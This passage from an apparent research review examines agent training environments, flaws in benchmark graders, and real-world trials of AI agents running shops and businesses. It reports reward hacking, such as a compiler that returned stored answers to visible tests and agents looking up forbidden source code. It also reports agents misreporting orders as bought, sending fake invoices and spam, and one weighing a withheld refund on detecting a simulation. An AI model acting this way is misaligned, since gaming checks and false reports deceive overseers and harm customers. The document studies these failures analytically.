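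Mehta and colleagues provide a cleaner test of transfer between fields, because their 363 office tasks include no software engineering. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, then used reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The model's success rate rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs and changes to existing software, a gain of about 42 of the 731 tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2 it rose from 44.9% to 47.7%.

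Toolathlon tests agents on long tasks that combine many tools. The score rose more there, from 22.2% to 31.8%, but this gain is weaker evidence of transfer because the training environments reused some of Toolathlon's tools. Mehta and colleagues ran the full training only once, so they do not claim that the gains are statistically significant.

### The results side by side

For each study, the table gives one result on a test similar to the training tasks and one on a less similar test, if the study reports both. Scores on different tests are not comparable.

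| Training set | Tasks or programs used | Model | Method | Closer test | More distant test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindForge | 562 | Qwen3.6-27B | imitation | rebuilding other programs: 37.98 to 49.51 | fixing bugs: 68.80 to 73.84 |
| *ProgramGym* | up to 1,648 | Qwen3.8-27B | imitation | rebuilding other programs: 34.87 to 42.84 | – |
| Falck and colleagues | 242 | Qwen3.6-27B directing GPT-5.5 | reinforcement learning | figures from science papers: beat two leading models on 60% of tasks | – |
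| Hu and colleagues | 1,170 | Qwen3.8-27B | reinforcement learning | Agents' Last Exam, part: 12 to 16 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, part: 4 to 10 |
| Shen and colleagues | up to 3,300 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | reinforcement learning | hidden mathematical problems: 0.204 to 0.815 | 365-day shop: 54,294 to 182,844 |
| WorkForge | about 16,000 | Qwen3.5-27B | imitation | GDPval: 79.4 to 82.4 | Agents' Last Exam: 32.7 to 33.9 |
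| *AgentMercury* | 3,200 | Qwen3.5-4B | reinforcement learning | business tasks: 12.3 to 15.7 | mathematics: 45.9 to 56.0 |
| Mehta and colleagues | 363 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | both | Toolathlon: 22.2 to 31.8 | changing existing software: 20.5 to 26.3 |

Gains on distant tests are usually a few percentage points, except in the shop and the mathematics competition. Their size has no obvious relation to the number of training tasks. Training on 363 office tasks produced a larger gain on software tests than training Qwen3.5-27B on 16,000 tasks produced on GDPval. But the tests and models differ too much to conclude that the number of tasks does not matter.

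When WorkForge's developers trained the raw model on 1,000 examples, it scored 15.7 on Agents' Last Exam; with 16,000 examples, it scored 28.7. This modestly supports Barnett and colleagues' forecast that training at larger scale will make models more general. But the larger set also covered more kinds of work, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of volume. The developers also trained the model by imitation, whereas the forecast was about reinforcement learning.

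### Longer competence or better habits

A trained agent may score higher because it can manage longer and more complicated work, or because it uses its tools more sensibly on work it could already do. Shen and colleagues came closest to separating these explanations by presenting the same problems in three ways. In the first, the model read the complete problem and answered it. In the second, it had all the numbers but had to act through the tools over many steps. In the third, it also had to find the numbers.

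| Form of the problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Complete written problem | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Many steps, numbers given | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Many steps, numbers hidden | 0.204 | 0.815 |

The original model could solve the problems on paper but not by acting step by step. Hiding the numbers made little further difference, so its main weakness was carrying out a plan whose early steps limited the later ones. In one task with seven periods, it used 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three periods and scored zero. The trained model planned for all seven periods and got full marks. In a related analysis, greater use of the code tool explained only 0.030 of an average gain of 0.443. The model seems to have learned more about extended work than just to use one tool more often, at least in these environments.

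The other studies give more evidence of improved habits. On SWE-Bench Pro, Mehta and colleagues' model ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. It also repeated lookups less often and added far fewer lines of code. These habits help in almost any software project, which may explain how training on office tasks improved an agent's programming.

Training can also teach a model to persist. After training on MindForge, Qwen3.6-27B used an average of 58 million tokens per ProgramBench task, 5.7 times as many as before, and explored more of the original program's behaviour. Both versions had the same limits, so the model learned, in part, to keep working. But the comparison does not show how well the original model would have done if it had been made to work as long. *ProgramGym*'s results suggest that it might have done much better, since repeated rounds of review raised an untrained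 model's score by more than training did.

Some habits that a model learns in training are specific to one scaffold. WorkForge's developers trained one model on attempts made in Claude Code and another on attempts made in a different scaffold, OpenClaw. On Agents' Last Exam, run in Claude Code, the first model scored 24.2 and the second 16.1. On a test that used OpenClaw, the second model scored 6.2 points higher than the first. A company that trains an agent in one scaffold and deploys it in another could therefore lose part of the benefit of training.

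Hu and colleagues also trained GLM-5.3-Flash, a model of about 320 billion parameters. Its first-attempt success on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks rose from 29% to 37%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts stayed at 56%. They conclude that training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve. Their 27-billion-parameter model solved more tasks within five attempts after training, but greater reliability can also produce that result. For example, if the chance of solving a task rises from 20% to 40% per attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in five attempts rises from 67% to 92%.

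Reliability matters for long projects because one failure can spoil everything that follows. But an agent that has become more reliable at eight-hour tasks has not necessarily learned to do a month-long project.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

Comparisons between a model and its own trained version are generally sounder than claims that a smaller model beats larger ones. *ProgramGym* reports that Qwen3.8-27B scored 55.71% with the Program-Agent scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.90% with only the simple mini-SWE-agent scaffold. Program-Agent added 20.84 points to Qwen's score but only 1.29 to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, so nobody can infer how much it would have added to Claude's.

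Hu and colleagues tested their 27-billion-parameter model on part of Agents' Last Exam. It solves 16% of the tasks on the first attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each solve 28%. They report that their model matched the other two, which is true if each model gets five attempts and only the best counts. All three then solve 28%.

Training probably caused Faraday's gain in the judge's scores, even if those scores are an imperfect measure of good science. Faraday uses GPT-5.5 to write its code, so it might beat GPT-5.5 alone simply because it adds a second model. But the same pairing did badly before training. Falck and colleagues also put GPT-5.5's instructions through 24 rounds of automatic revision, which barely helped.

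Some baseline scores vary too much between runs to support a comparison. On telephone-support tasks, the larger model in *AgentMercury* averaged 49.1 over three runs before training, with a standard deviation of 49.8. Three scores between 0 and 100 can produce those figures only if one is close to 0 and another close to 100. One of the runs may have failed for technical reasons, so the rise to 68.9 after training is weak evidence that training helped. The business test is more dependable because its scores varied much less between runs.

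Four of the eight studies also leave unclear how much of the gain came from the teacher models. MindForge, *ProgramGym*, WorkForge and Mehta and colleagues all trained a student model on other models' attempts, although Mehta and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. Training on the same teachers' long, competent attempts at other tasks might have produced part of the gains. A useful control would be to train the student on an equal amount of the teacher's work on ordinary tasks. The four studies that used only reinforcement learning avoid this problem, though Faraday still depended on a model to judge its work.

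### What this means for frontier models

The largest model in these studies has about 320 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 40 billion. Small models make some basic mistakes that frontier models have largely overcome, so part of the small models' improvement may not carry over to frontier models. In *AgentMercury*, for example, the small model gained 10.1 points in mathematics, while the larger one gained 0.9.

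Other gains were about the same or greater for larger models. On the business test in the same study, the small model gained 3.4 points and the larger one 3.3. Hu and colleagues' progress rewards raised first-attempt success on the Terminal-Bench 3.0 tasks by five points for the 27-billion-parameter model and seven for the 320-billion-parameter model. Each comparison covers only two model sizes, and none of the models was the best available at the time.

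The imitation results are the least relevant to a leading laboratory, which has no stronger model to copy. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a stronger model, but it needs tasks hard enough to challenge the model being trained. To create such tasks, Shen and colleagues used a frozen copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to build environments and trained another copy in them. Because the frozen copy could see the solved problem, it could create tasks that the other copy could not yet do. On their largest tasks, the trained copy's score rose from 0.085 to 0.946.

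A model can also learn to build environments. *AgentMercury* trained one on records of how its own companies were constructed. After training, the model turned 83.3% of new business descriptions into valid environments, up from 3.3% and equal to Claude Opus 4.8's rate. The validity checks covered the environments' structure, though, and agents may still learn very little from a valid environment.

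Frontier developers have probably already trained their models on many similar tasks, so another thousand may add less than a thousand did for the models in these studies. The available figures on their use of environments, such as the number used to train GLM-5 and Anthropic's reported budget, are mostly about quantity, so they show that developers expect the environments to help but not how much they do. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop leading models, have let staff publish scores from before and after training on environments, though for fairly small models. To produce a comparable result for a frontier model, a laboratory would have to train two versions that differed only in whether they had used the environments, which would be expensive.

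## Audits: reaching the end state without doing the work

The training studies measure every gain by a grader's scores, and graders sometimes accept wrong work or reject correct work. Even when a grader scores the final result correctly, the agent may have taken the answer from a source such as the original code instead of doing the work. To find these failures, researchers test graders on attempts of known quality or ask experts to review past verdicts.

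### Wrong work that passes

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested the graders of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-Bench. They started with each task's reference solution and made small changes to it:

- The unchanged reference solution should pass.
- An attempt that does nothing should fail.
- A near miss, which omits one step or slightly changes one value, should fail.
- The reference solution with a harmless extra step, such as looking up a record, should pass.

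The graders judged all of these attempts correctly on 89 tasks (61%). On another 33 tasks, they rejected the idle attempt but accepted at least one near miss, and on average they rejected only 53% of near misses. On the remaining 24, all from the airline, the correct response leaves the database unchanged. The graders checked nothing else on 23 of these, so an agent that did nothing would get full marks.

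No grader in this audit rejected a correct attempt. But those attempts differed from the reference solution only by a harmless addition, so the result is weak evidence that the graders would accept a correct solution that takes a different approach.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, which several of the training studies used to measure their gains. They confirmed an error in 27 of them by running an example through the real grader. In one data-processing task, the grader compares five totals but does not check which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks to a database that assigns every transaction to an unknown customer. Another grader accepts a statistical analysis of random numbers because it searches the code for expected patterns and never runs it. An agent benefits from such a flaw only if its work is wrong in the way the grader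 does not detect, so these errors do not show how many published scores are too high.

The simulated tools can be faulty too. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, describe a problem in MedAgentBench, a test that uses simulated medical records. Its tool returns a success message for each change to a record, but no record changes. The grader checks only whether the agent sent the right request. MedAgentBench's designers chose this simplification and described it in their paper, but the agent isn't told. An agent that rereads the record to check its work would find the old data, so training in such an environment could discourage checking.

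### Right work that fails

SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of fixing reported bugs, has the opposite problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of its 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

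- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the code. One test looks for a function by a name that the task never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because this sample contains only tasks that o3 found hard. If none of the other tasks had flaws, the overall rate would be about 16%. ProgramBench and MirrorCode compare only what the programs do, so they don't test the code's internal details.

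Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 attempts scored as failures on five benchmarks in which agents use websites and desktop software. They judged 15.3% of these scores to be wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of cases the agent had done the task, and in 4.7% the task was broken. The error rate was 17.5% for OSWorld, where one task asks for the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. It was zero for WorkArena, which checks records in business software, but that sample had only 24 attempts.

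Wrongly failing an agent's work matters more as agents improve. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 5% of all tasks, whatever the agent does. These mistakes make up a tenth of the recorded failures for an agent that scores 50%, and half for an agent that scores 90%.

Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they could not find wrong passes. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), in which agents revive old software, reports 28 defects in its graders, of which 24 caused wrong failures and only two caused wrong passes. In all but one case, the developers had first blamed the model. How they looked for errors may also explain these results, since people tend to investigate a surprising failure but may not notice a surprising pass. Zhang and colleagues deliberately looked for both kinds of error, and found more graders that were too lenient than too strict.

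*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert review of the full records of 496 attempts at tool-use tasks, including τ²-Bench's shop tasks. The experts disagreed with the grader on 92 attempts (18.5%), some of which it had wrongly passed and others wrongly failed. On LiveMCPBench, which uses a language model as the judge, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 evaluations of the same setup.

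### Work that fits only the visible tests

Even when every test is correct, a score can mislead because the agent may have fitted its work to the tests it can see. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 30 programming tasks. Their reference versions range from about 1,500 lines for a reader of a common data format to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel.

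The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The held-out tests combine the same features in ways that the specification also requires. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Visible tests for a database program might check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups. A held-out test might require all three in one query. If an agent's program passes 57 of 60 visible tests (95%) and 54 of 90 held-out tests (60%), the gap is 35 percentage points.

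The table shows some of the actual results.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's C compiler with stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| A genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| An SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Nicholas Carlini's C compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The program with a gap of 97 points recognized the visible test cases and returned answers that Codex had stored in advance, without compiling anything. Codex had written a genuine compiler earlier in the same run, but an automatic search procedure chose between versions by their scores on the visible tests, so it selected the one with stored answers.

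Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together, as in the SQL database. Calling this defect "reward hacking" is misleading, because an honest programmer who could not get the features to work together would leave the same gap. The database figure is also imprecise, since that task has only 11 held-out tests.

Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. In one comparison, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the SQL database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and it barely changed on several other tasks. Some agents therefore seem to have lacked information about what to build, and others the ability to build it.

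Carlini's compiler, built by a team of Claude agents, was not developed for SpecBench. Nearly all of its gap came from failing to reject invalid C programs. The tests used in its development contained only valid programs, so nothing had prompted the agents to handle invalid ones. About half of the held-out tests came from that development suite, so the compiler might do worse on entirely new tests.

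### How the gap varies by model and length

All the models in SpecBench passed nearly all the visible tests, so only the held-out tests separated them. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores, but even the strongest had a gap. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, had gaps of about 43 to 48 points under all three search procedures. The gap varied more with the search procedure in Codex and the open-source scaffold OpenCode. These models date from early 2026 or before, so current models may do better.

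The gap also grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the number of lines. The largest gap was 21 points for programs with fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points for those with more than 25,000. But size explained only about 21% of the variation, so it doesn't predict the gap in a single run well.

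Length may not be the only cause, because the longer tasks also had fewer tests per line of code. The short programs averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or one test for every 96 lines. The long ones averaged 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests, or one for every 844. Holding the number of tests per line constant would help show how much of the growth comes from length itself. ProgramBench has roughly one test for every 11 lines, based on its medians.

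### Looking up the answer

Agents can sometimes avoid the work by finding the original program's source code. ProgramBench normally blocks the internet, but in a side experiment Yang and colleagues gave four models access and told them not to look up the code. Nine language-model judges then reviewed each attempt, and a task was flagged if at least five found a violation.

The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. Most of the violations involved looking up source code. For the three stronger models, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks. These rates may overstate how unreliable the judges are, because a single dissent among the nine judges counts as disagreement. If each judge independently made a mistake on 5% of tasks, at least one would dissent on about 37% of them.

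Many of the disagreements were about what the rule meant. In one attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the code of libraries that the original program probably used, but not the code of the program itself. Five judges called this cheating and four did not. In another, the model read the project's public documentation online, and four of the nine judges called that cheating. Yang and colleagues decided that blocking the internet was simpler than settling such cases.

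The coding company Cursor found a similar problem in tests of bug fixing. In a stricter setup that removed access to known fixes, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Multilingual fell from 91.2% to 82.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Cursor has a commercial interest in comparing models, but this result counts against its own product.

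### Remembering the answer

The original programs in ProgramBench are public, so a model may remember their code from training even without internet access. Yang and colleagues tried to limit this recall by requiring models to write each program in a different language from the original. The requirement lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but raised those of three GPT models.

The lower Opus scores are consistent with those models having relied on memory, but the models may instead be worse at programming in the languages they had to use. The higher GPT scores show that those models did not depend on copying remembered code line by line, though they could still have translated it or remembered how the original program behaved. The rule also changed less than it seems to, because models had already chosen a different language in half of the main runs. The experiment therefore cannot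 show how much memory contributed to any model's score.

OpenAI found more direct evidence of contamination in SWE-bench Verified. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task text. In one task, the tests require a setting that the description does not mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

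Contamination can therefore make a bad test look fair. An agent that works only from the description fails, while one that remembers the original fix passes, so the grader seems to distinguish weak agents from strong ones. MindForge's gain on this benchmark is somewhat easier to trust, because it is the difference between two versions of one model that had seen the same public code before the extra training.

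### MirrorCode's defences

Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which an exploit that solved no tasks scored 100% on three well-known coding benchmarks. The graders trusted tests that ran in an environment the agent could alter. MirrorCode's design rules out this kind of exploit. Besides the held-out tests, Epoch AI describes two protections in the way it scores the code:

- The grader copies the agent's code to a separate sandbox that does not contain the original program, so a copy that secretly runs the original will fail.
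- The grader compares the program's recorded output with the original's outside the sandbox where the agent worked, so the agent cannot interfere with the scoring.

Epoch AI also told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded with the current scaffold. This is better evidence that the scaffold prevents cheating than the absence of cheating in ordinary runs, where an agent may not have tried. But a more capable agent might find a way to cheat that these agents missed.

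The held-out tests should catch stored answers, but unlike SpecBench's, they are not designed to combine features in new ways, so they may be worse at revealing features that fail to work together.

None of these measures prevents a model from remembering the original code, so Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorization. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs, which suggests that an agent can rebuild a program without having memorized it. They also failed to rebuild some programs that did show signs of memorization, but these failures are harder to interpret because a program may be both familiar and too difficult.

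Epoch AI concludes that memorization did not dominate the MirrorCode results but cannot rule out that it contributed. A model may know a program's general design even if it cannot reproduce the code. Rein and MirrorCode's other developers expect the abilities it measures to carry over to unseen programs. This is plausible, but testing it would require code that no model has seen. MirrorCode keeps three of its 25 programs private, which makes it harder for AI developers to train on those tasks but does not help with contamination if the original code is public.

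### Why flaws matter more in training

An occasional wrong pass raises a test score only slightly, but in training it can determine what the agent learns. Suppose an agent attempts a hard task 16 times, and 15 attempts fail honestly while one exploits a flaw and passes. In a test, the agent scores 6% instead of zero. In group-based training, the exploit gets an advantage of about 3.87 and each honest failure gets about −0.26, so the algorithm makes the exploit more likely and the honest attempts less likely.

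Hard tasks are especially vulnerable to exploits because honest successes are rare. If an agent solves a task properly in 0.1% of attempts and exploits a flaw in 1%, about ten of every eleven rewarded attempts will be exploits. As training makes the exploit more common, the agent has fewer chances to find the honest solution.

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) argues that wrong failures are less harmful because they can slow learning but do not reward bad work. It measures neither effect. The argument holds if the grader rejects every attempt, since the group then provides no training signal. But if 16 attempts all fix a bug correctly and the test accepts only the four that happen to use a certain function name, the other 12 get a negative advantage of about −0.58. The algorithm then discourages good solutions and teaches the agent to guess the name.

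Random errors in a judge's scores are less of a problem than a consistent flaw, which rewards the same shortcut every time. If a judge sometimes gives the same work different scores, the errors partly cancel out over many attempts, although they still slow learning.

Some experiments suggest that training makes exploits more common. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. They also cite Khalifa and colleagues, who found that severe reward hacking could follow in later reinforcement learning when 1% of the examples a model imitated involved cheating. This is a particular concern for training sets built from a teacher's attempts, because a few undetected shortcuts could affect the student.

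Repeated selection can have a similar effect without changing the model. In an earlier study of 43 tasks to speed up GPU programs, Zhao and colleagues compared the share of tasks that improved on the agent's own test with the share that improved in realistic use. The gap grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 optimization steps to 57.8 after 100.

Testers can correct their scores when they discover a flaw, as CORE-Bench's developers did. A laboratory that discovers one after training has a harder job because the model has already learned from the bad rewards. The laboratory may have to return to an earlier version of the model and retrain it with a better grader.

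## Comparisons with real, open-ended work

An environment with an accurate grader can still be a poor guide to real work, because its designer may have left out whatever makes the work hard. Researchers can check for this by giving agents real work, such as running a shop with paying customers, making a software change that a maintainer has to approve, investigating an unpublished research question, or completing a job that a client once paid a freelancer to do. These comparisons are expensive, often small, and seldom possible to repeat exactly.

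### A shop in an office

The most direct comparison is in business, because Andon Labs, which built Vending-Bench, has also put agents in charge of real machines and shops. In early 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves. They also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, so the shop was partly simulated.

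The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that the agent ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

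Many of these losses began in conversation, and the first Vending-Bench hardly tested conversation with customers. It simulates buyers with a formula that turns a price into a number of sales, so they cannot ask for discounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had more than quadrupled its money on average in that simulation, so success there was little guarantee that a model would refuse discounts to real customers who asked for them.

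By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. In one promotion, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold $50 of store credit for $1. One customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let them pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone questioned the promotion, the agent worked out that the orders would cost about $493,000 to fill, against $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders.

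The customers at the AI companies tried to trick the agents several times a day at most sites, and Andon Labs accepts that this makes the test less realistic. The agents would probably have lost less money in an ordinary office. But a shop open to the public will have some customers like this, and one of them can wipe out the profit from many drink sales.

### What improved, and what the simulation borrowed

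Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that went much better, with few loss-making weeks by the end. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, track its customers in a database, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was a procedure that required the agent to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

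Adding a second agent as chief executive was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic notes that both agents used the same model and had many of the same weaknesses.

Nobody can tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from better models, because the tools and instructions changed too. The staff had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which would have improved the results even if nothing else had changed.

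The remaining failures involved law and trust more than arithmetic. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper, which had no authority to hire anyone, offered someone $10 an hour to guard the refrigerator, less than California's minimum wage. It also believed an employee's unsupported account of a vote on the chief executive's name, and announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive.

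Andon Labs says the real machines inspired the unreliable suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds in *Vending-Bench 2*. Suppliers may also advertise one thing and try to sell another, or go out of business. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. But the list of changes does not include customers who bargain, people who lie about their authority, or enforced employment law. These are difficult to simulate, since a model playing the customer would need to be as inventive as the people who used the real machines.

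By June 2026, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs thought that people could not run a vending machine much better than an agent could (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). This is hard to reconcile with results from the simulated business in Vending-Bench 2, where the top leaderboard score, from GPT-6 Astra, is about a quarter of what Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn. The simulation may reward skilled negotiation more than a real office vending machine does, or the estimate may be too high. Petersson's remark is also an impression from someone who promotes the idea of AI-run companies, and no person ran a comparable machine alongside the agent.

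A trial with about 25 journalists showed a weakness that a single machine may hide. They asked an agent to buy supplies for a conference. It refused requests for firearms and was not fooled by a forged letter from the hotel. But when dozens of requests arrived together, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the event and the goods arrived just in time, so a grader that checked only whether the supplies were there would have passed it.

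### A store and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with employees. An agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers at its San Francisco store. The store is as much an experiment as a shop, and an employee told Axios that the staff were not pushing sales (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Its poor results are therefore only a rough measure of the agent's commercial ability.

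Luna's hardest decisions have been about people. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna forgot the lateness policy it had written, and later dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs, which formally employs the staff, also guarantees their pay. These protections are sensible, but they mean the real store does not fully test how an agent handles actions it cannot undo.

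The company's café in Stockholm opened in mid-April with an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Futurism cites an Associated Press report that the café took in $5,700 in early sales while spending more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Any new café has opening costs, but some of the spending was plainly foolish. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week of stock, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones.

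A simulated shop has no equivalent of these errors because each product is little more than a name, a cost and a level of demand. An agent can sell a product without knowing what preparation it needs before sale.

Simulated staff don't need time off either. According to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, a barista complained that Mona sent messages at all hours of the night, forgot holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. These problems might not reduce the café's bank balance for months, but could then do so all at once if the staff resigned.

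Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5. In a 2026 talk, Petersson said that the new model seemed to do better, but that the two periods were hard to compare because Gemini had been in charge during a burst of newspaper coverage. Gemini had agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount, but GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate. It turned down an influencer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers in exchange for something free. Petersson thought the offer might have been a good deal.

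GPT-5.5 also misinterpreted sales data when Andon Labs asked it to justify the café's opening hours. It concluded that the current hours were the best because there had been no sales at any other time, but the café had never been open at any other time. In a simulation such as Vending-Bench, an agent can do well by studying the records it has. Here it needed to notice that the records could not be used to tell whether other hours would be better, and then to try different hours.

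Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days in November, compared with the 50 to 80 customers a day who came out of curiosity in the spring. On many days, the tokens Mona used cost at least as much as the café took in.

### Businesses started from nothing

Petersson's agents took over premises that someone had already chosen. Two later tests also left the agent to decide what to sell. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, September 2026) describes a test that gave each of seven models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for work it had not done. Fake invoices across the test totalled $12,431, and Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled them. Grok 4.5 collected about 780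 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them unwanted e-mail. Almost every agent chose to pause for most of its time, in one case for more than 40 hours. The models cost about $2,800 to run, nearly eight times what they spent on real transactions.

Andon Labs published a more controlled version in December. Three of the newest models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers could not get just by asking a chatbot. The agents could advertise, take payments and create other agents to help. All 15 businesses lost money.

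| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists losses for the individual businesses that total $2,742, excluding the cost of running the models. Astra came first by spending very little, and it applied the delivery rule so literally that it turned away customers it could have served. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. Scoring agents by their bank balance can therefore reward inactivity, whether the money is real or simulated. Designers of workplace tests remove this defect by withholding credit for inactivity.

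Fable was the only model that sold things steadily, mainly energy reports for builders' permits and printed programmes for funerals. It turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. That rate is based on only eleven sales, but the true rate was probably still below about 3%. New businesses may also convert fewer visitors than established ones.

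Three days is too short to judge a strategy of building a reputation or winning repeat customers. Even the 50-day version of CEO-Bench had this problem. The real-world test is therefore better evidence of how agents start businesses than of whether those businesses could eventually have succeeded.

### Repeating a real event

Real businesses produce surprises that a designer would not think of, but each surprise happens only once. For example, Gemini agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches while running one of Andon Labs' radio stations. The incident showed that this failure was possible, but nobody can run a thousand similar stations to measure how common it is.

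Simulations can be repeated, but agents sometimes recognise them. Petersson described a run in which Claude Fable considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated, so nobody would be hurt. A low refund rate in such a run is hard to interpret because it may show how the agent would treat real customers, or only how it treats simulated ones.

Andon Labs copies a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's whole history, and continues from there in simulation. Petersson says this makes agents much less likely to suspect a test, especially in the first few turns. When the company replayed the request for the song 25 times with each of four models, Grok 4.3 played it more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. A model that refused all 25 times could still have a true failure rate of up to about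 11%.

The method suits single decisions best, because the longer the copy runs, the more of its history comes from simulated customers and the more it resembles an ordinary constructed environment. It would help a designer test whether an agent gives away a discount, but not whether the agent can keep a café in business until next summer.

### Passing tests and satisfying a maintainer

In software, researchers can make this comparison without running a company. METR has twice had agents attempt changes that open-source projects needed and asked the projects' maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, whether they would accept them.

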